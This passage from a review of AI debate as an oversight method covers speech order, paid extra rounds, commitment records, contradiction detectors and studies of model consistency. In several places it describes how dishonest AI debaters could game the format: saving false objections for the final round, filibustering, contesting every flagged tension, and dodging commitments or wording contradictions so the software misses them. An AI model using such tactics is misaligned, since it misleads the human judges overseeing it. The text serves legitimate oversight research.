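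Simultaneous speeches are the most common remedy. In their October 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write without seeing each other's current speech, then ran each debate again with the arguments in the opposite order. This treats two rival answers equally, but it works less well for a proposer and a critic, because the critic can still save a false objection for the final round.

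With simultaneous speeches, the designer also can't check for the warning sign that Kovařík and Carey recommend looking for, a large difference between the two speaking orders. Randomizing the order is just as fair on average and lets the designer measure that difference.

Giving the proposer a final reply directly solves the critic's problem, but Arcadia Alignment's results on Lean proofs show that the reply can save wrong answers from rejection as well as right ones.

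None of these experiments tested the proposal to let a debater give up points for an extra round, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and an extra round deducts 0.3. If an honest proposer faces a false final objection, and a reply would raise its chance of winning from 40 to 90 per cent, requesting the round gains it 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points on average. A dishonest proposer facing a true objection might raise its chance only from 10 to 20 per cent, so requesting the round would lose it 0.2 points on average. The deduction would then discourage the dishonest debater from prolonging the debate while still making it worthwhile for the honest one to reply.

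This depends on the judge responding to the content of the reply. If speaking last raised anyone's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, both proposers would pay for the last word, and so would a critic who could buy the next round. A designer should therefore test the judge with empty or irrelevant final replies before charging for extra rounds.

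## Tests of whether language models keep commitments and notice contradictions

A judge who responds to the content of a late reply also has to notice when that reply conflicts with something the debater said ten turns earlier. In a long debate, software could help by recording each debater's commitments and flagging conflicts. Logicians have written rules for such records since 1970, but the rules apply only after someone has labelled the moves and put the statements into a standard form. Language models argue in ordinary prose, so software has to translate that prose first, and any mistake can create a false contradiction or hide a real one.

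### Language models in Prakken's game

Snaith and Wells (2024), in *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models*, described early work on using a dialogue game to regulate a language model's side of a conversation. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 free-text debates under a version of Prakken's rules. Debaters have six moves:

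| Move | Permitted replies |
|---|---|
| Claim p | Ask why p, claim not-p, concede p, or question p |
| Why p? | Give reasons for p, claim those reasons, or retract p |
| p since S | Ask why a premise in S is true, concede it, or question it |
| Question p (ask for the other side's view) | Claim p, claim not-p, or retract p |
| Concede p | None |
| Retract p | None |

A language model labels each sentence as one of these moves. Further prompts then update the speaker's commitment store by Prakken's rules, skipping any claim or reason that the store already holds in other words. Debaters lose if they concede the opponent's opening claim or retract their own.

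The researchers tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model debated alone, as a team of specialized agents, and as a team that could look up arguments in a database. These nine AI debaters and 13 computer science students argued about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. When crowdworkers compared short excerpts, all nine AI debaters ranked above every student. In the ranking based on who won under the rules, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places.

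Robinson and colleagues see this as a gap between fluency and logical strength. But a model lost only if it judged that it had conceded or retracted its own main claim, and no independent judge checked, so a model that never gave in couldn't lose, however often it contradicted itself. The instructions for the teams of agents also ranked concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves. The results may therefore reflect unwillingness to concede as much as logical strength.

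The study gives no figure for how often models broke the rules or contradicted themselves. Its update prompts check for duplicates, concessions and retractions, but not for conflicts among a speaker's own commitments. If Alice said that the auditor finished the report in March and later said June, the store could hold both dates, or the duplicate check might treat the two statements as the same and discard the second.

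The models also labelled moves unreliably. On a test set of 60 sentences, the three models had average F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.62 across the six moves, mostly because they confused "why" with "question". Without "why", GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78. This confusion affects the burden of production. If Bob asks why the auditor finished in March and the software labels this as "question", Alice may repeat her claim without supporting it.

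### Do models follow the debates they take part in?

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE, a game derived from Mackenzie's DC. Under the original rules, the model sometimes challenged every statement its human opponent made, one by one. This is the filibustering that Prakken warned about, and the researchers had to limit the number of questions and add rules for conceding.

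The researchers then collected 51 debates, some between people and models and some between two models. Five professional annotators assessed the arguments, and four other models answered the same questions about the transcripts. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The annotators' agreement with one another on argument quality averaged 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6.

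One question was whether a speaker's reasons were consistent with each other and with the claim they supported. GPT-4o scored 0.6 on this question, while Phi-3.5 did no better than chance. The models' own verdicts were often inconsistent. On average, models chose the debater they had given the most points as the winner 55 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models don't understand debates. The models' disagreement with annotators is indirect evidence for that, especially disagreement about who won, since the annotators' agreement with one another on that question was only 0.41. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones are now available. Still, the study is a good reason to test any model on contradictions before letting it judge them.

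Debaters can also misjudge how well they are doing. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 policy debates between different models, on motions that spelled out what each side had to prove. After each of three speeches, the debaters privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should average 50 per cent. They averaged 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches and 83.3 per cent after the final ones. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75 per cent.

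Each debater gave its final estimate of its chance of winning before seeing the opponent's last speech, so some disagreement in a single debate could be reasonable, but that can't explain an average estimate of 83 per cent. When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. Telling them that their chance was exactly 50 per cent lowered their opening average to 50 per cent, but it rose to 57.1 per cent by the end.

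Two such estimates conflict even though neither debater has contradicted itself, so comparing each debater's statements only with its own earlier ones would not reveal the conflict. Overconfidence matters for rules that rely on debaters' own judgement, such as letting them resign or buy extra rounds, because overconfident debaters would resign too late and buy rounds that weren't worth buying.

### Proposing conflicts and proving them

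In *Elenchus*, Allen (2026) describes a system in which a person sets out a position and a language model challenges it. The system records what the person asserts and denies. When the model identifies an apparent conflict among these statements, it proposes a "tension". The person can retract a statement, refine one to remove the conflict, or contest the tension. If the person accepts the tension, the system records the inference behind it.

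Suppose Alice has said that the auditor finished the report in March and that it quotes a speech given in May. She could retract the March date, refine it by saying that she meant the first draft, or contest the apparent conflict by saying that the speaker had circulated the text in advance.

Allen tried the system on a 350-word passage from a web standard for describing where data comes from. The respondent was an expert who had co-edited the standard. The model extracted ten commitments and raised seven challenges, and the expert ended with 19 commitments after withdrawing one. Six of the challenges matched design problems documented in a published history of the standard. Allen offers this single session as an illustration. The session did not measure how many tensions the model missed, and Allen acknowledges that neither participant would notice the missed ones.

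Elenchus lets the respondent decide whether a tension between their claims is real, which makes sense for experts who want to clarify their own views. In an AI debate, a dishonest debater could contest every tension, so the judge would have to rule on the contested ones, using the reasons each side gives.

Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, want a logical proof instead of a model's opinion. They propose translating a dialogue into logic and checking that

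Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥.

Here Σ_P contains the rules of the dialogue, Σ_D the participants' assertions, and Σ_V the properties the designer requires. The formula means that no contradiction follows from all three together. For example, the check fails if a model asserts that p leads to q and that q leads to r, but the designer requires that r not follow from p.

A failed check, like an internal critique, shows that something is wrong but not what. The model may have broken a rule or made incompatible claims, or the designer may have written a bad requirement. Nieves and colleagues report no measurements and leave open how to translate a model's ordinary text into logic reliably. The proof depends on the accuracy of that translation.

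### Missed contradictions and false alarms

Extracting claims from a dialogue can remove the context that makes a contradiction visible. *VISTA* (2025) reports tests on dialogues in which a model contradicts something it said earlier. GPT-5's F1 score was about 25 out of 100 when it checked extracted claims without the full dialogue, 86 when it also had the dialogue, and 89 when it judged the dialogue directly. The other four models did best with both the extracted claims and the dialogue. A list of commitments may therefore be most useful to a weak judge, if the judge can also see the transcript.

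*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) uses a language model to extract claims and fixed rules to compare them. The software stores each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "skipping breakfast", "slows" and "metabolism". If a later turn includes the claim that skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate, the rules detect the negation and flag both statements. The software also distinguishes properties that can have several values, such as a report's authors, from those that can have only one, such as its completion date.

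On test dialogues built around particular kinds of conflict, this system had an average F1 score of 79.8, compared with 60.4 for GPT-4o reading the full history. It scored lowest, at 71, on conflicting numbers. These results are weak evidence about real debates because there were only six dialogues, and Shil and Samui designed them around their own system's mechanisms. The most common failures came from splitting claims badly and failing to work out which names referred to the same thing.

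A worked example in the same paper contains a likely false alarm. After two turns about breakfast and metabolism, the assistant says that carbohydrates are a preferred fuel source. This contradicts nothing, but the software gives it a logical coherence score of 0.55. Under the published rules, a turn fails if any score is below 0.60, but Shil and Samui describe this one as passing.

When the user asks for a revision, the software doesn't compare the new statement with the one it replaces. A debate would need a similar exception for hypothetical arguments. If Bob asks Alice to suppose that the auditor finished in June, her next answers shouldn't count as contradicting her March date. As another safeguard, the software excludes everything in a very low-scoring turn from later contradiction checks. This would let a debater escape a commitment by making it in a sufficiently bad speech.

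Designers also disagree about what a contradiction is. The instructions in *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations to test AI judges, give changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors" as an example. Both descriptions can be true, since one of several factors can be the main one. The annotation rules in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) are stricter. Two passages contradict each other only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same measure, and cannot both be true. The model must also not have withdrawn either passage or offered it as an alternative. For example, an answer meets this test if it counts six circles in a picture and then lists three on the left and four on the right.

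The strict definition excludes honest corrections, but also cases where a debater gradually weakens a claim to avoid defending it. Such a shift is often worth pointing out to a judge, who can ask which version the debater means without treating the change as a lie.

*Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) treats speakers as committed to what they imply in context as well as to what their words conventionally mean. If Bob asks whether the auditor finished in March and Alice replies that the covering letter has a March date, most listeners will take her to mean yes. Recording only her literal words lets her mislead the judge without committing herself, but a record of what she implied depends on how someone interprets her. Bob can avoid both problems by asking her to answer yes or no.

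### Does consistency predict truth?

Researchers have long hoped that, when they don't know the right answer, they could use contradictions to find errors. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model cross-examined another to expose factual errors. The same year, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks for models whose decisions people can't easily verify. Later work, such as *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), measures a model's credibility by its consistency across contexts.

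There is evidence that consistent answers are more likely to be correct. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.79 between larger models' accuracy and the share of their answers that stayed the same when researchers reworded the questions. That figure compares scores on whole datasets, so a judge can't use it to decide how far to trust a particular answer. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) offers more relevant evidence, reporting that when three ways of prompting a model produced the same answer, that answer was more likely to be correct. However, even the most accurate models often gave different answers when the prompting method changed, and on one set of questions their consistency reached only 59.7 per cent.

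Consistency can fail to indicate accuracy on hard questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measures how often AI agents take the same steps when they repeat a task. On easy tasks, consistent behaviour went with higher accuracy for three of four models, by 6.8 to 16.5 percentage points. On hard tasks, automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong, or 85 per cent. The researchers judged that the agent had really settled on a wrong answer in about 70 per cent of those 52, so the automatic scoring had exaggerated the problem. They also defined hard tasks as those that models usually got wrong, so a high error rate is unsurprising. Even so, consistency was little guide to correctness on hard tasks, where a judge would most need one.

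In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models selected genes that met a statistical threshold. They usually returned the same list every time, but some lists had no genes in common with the correct one. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that in a medical case study, more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for benchmark performance. A model's check of its own answer will miss a mistake if the model uses the same mistaken idea to write the answer and to check it.

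In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question once in its most predictable setting and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Searching for contradictions becomes less useful as models improve, because inconsistent errors become rarer while self-consistent ones remain. Suppose that in 100 answers, a weak model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 7 self-consistent ones, while a stronger model makes 5 inconsistent and 7 self-consistent ones. The search could catch at most 81 per cent of the weak model's errors but only 42 per cent of the stronger model's.

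Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors using AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that measured how much a model's answers varied scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This follows largely from the definition, since such a detector can't pick up errors that never vary. But methods that don't depend on variation also did worse on self-consistent errors. When Llama 3.1 8B assessed whether its own answers to science questions were true, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.63.

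Copies of a debater may all repeat its false belief under cross-examination, but a different model may be more likely to notice the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding information from a second model's internal activity also made self-consistent errors easier to detect in all the models that Tan and colleagues tested. These results favour debates between different models, although a model that avoids its opponent's mistake may still be unable to refute it.

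Models can also contradict themselves by mistake, without any dishonesty. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gives examples involving simple relations such as "before" and "after". Sometimes a model asked how A relates to B first worked out how B relates to A, then failed to reverse the answer. The researchers tried to make models more consistent but found no effective way to make them both consistent and truthful. A developer who rewards only consistency might therefore get debaters that repeat the same mistakes more often.

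### What a practical commitment record would need

Each entry should include the debater's exact words, a link to the surrounding passage and a plain restatement of the claim. As soon as the debater makes the claim, the software should prompt a fresh copy of the debater to check the restatement. If the copy rejects the restatement, the judge can compare it with the original wording before the opponent bases an attack on it.

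The same step can set the definitions of terms. In the audit dispute, Alice would have to say whether "finished" means the first draft or the signed version, and the software would attach her answer to every later use of the word. To use another meaning, she would have to give it another name. Dates, units and hypothetical assumptions need similar labels, because many statements that seem to contradict each other concern different conditions.

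Retracting a statement should change its status without deleting it. If Alice withdraws the March date, the judge should still be able to see when and why she did so. Any argument that depended on the date should automatically lose its support, so that she can't withdraw the date and keep the conclusion she drew from it.

The software that looks for conflicts also needs checking, because small error rates add up over many comparisons. Twenty statements form 190 pairs. If the software has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each pair, and these errors are independent, an honest debater has an 85 per cent chance of facing at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require an error rate of no more than about one pair in 3,700. An alarm should therefore prompt the judge to read both passages and hear the debater's explanation, and should never decide the debate automatically.

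Developers can measure false alarms by running the software on honest debates that include corrections, hypothetical arguments and changes of topic. They can measure how many contradictions it misses by planting some, including subtle ones that depend on three or more statements. They should repeat both tests after training the debaters, because training may teach them to word their contradictions in ways the software doesn't recognize.
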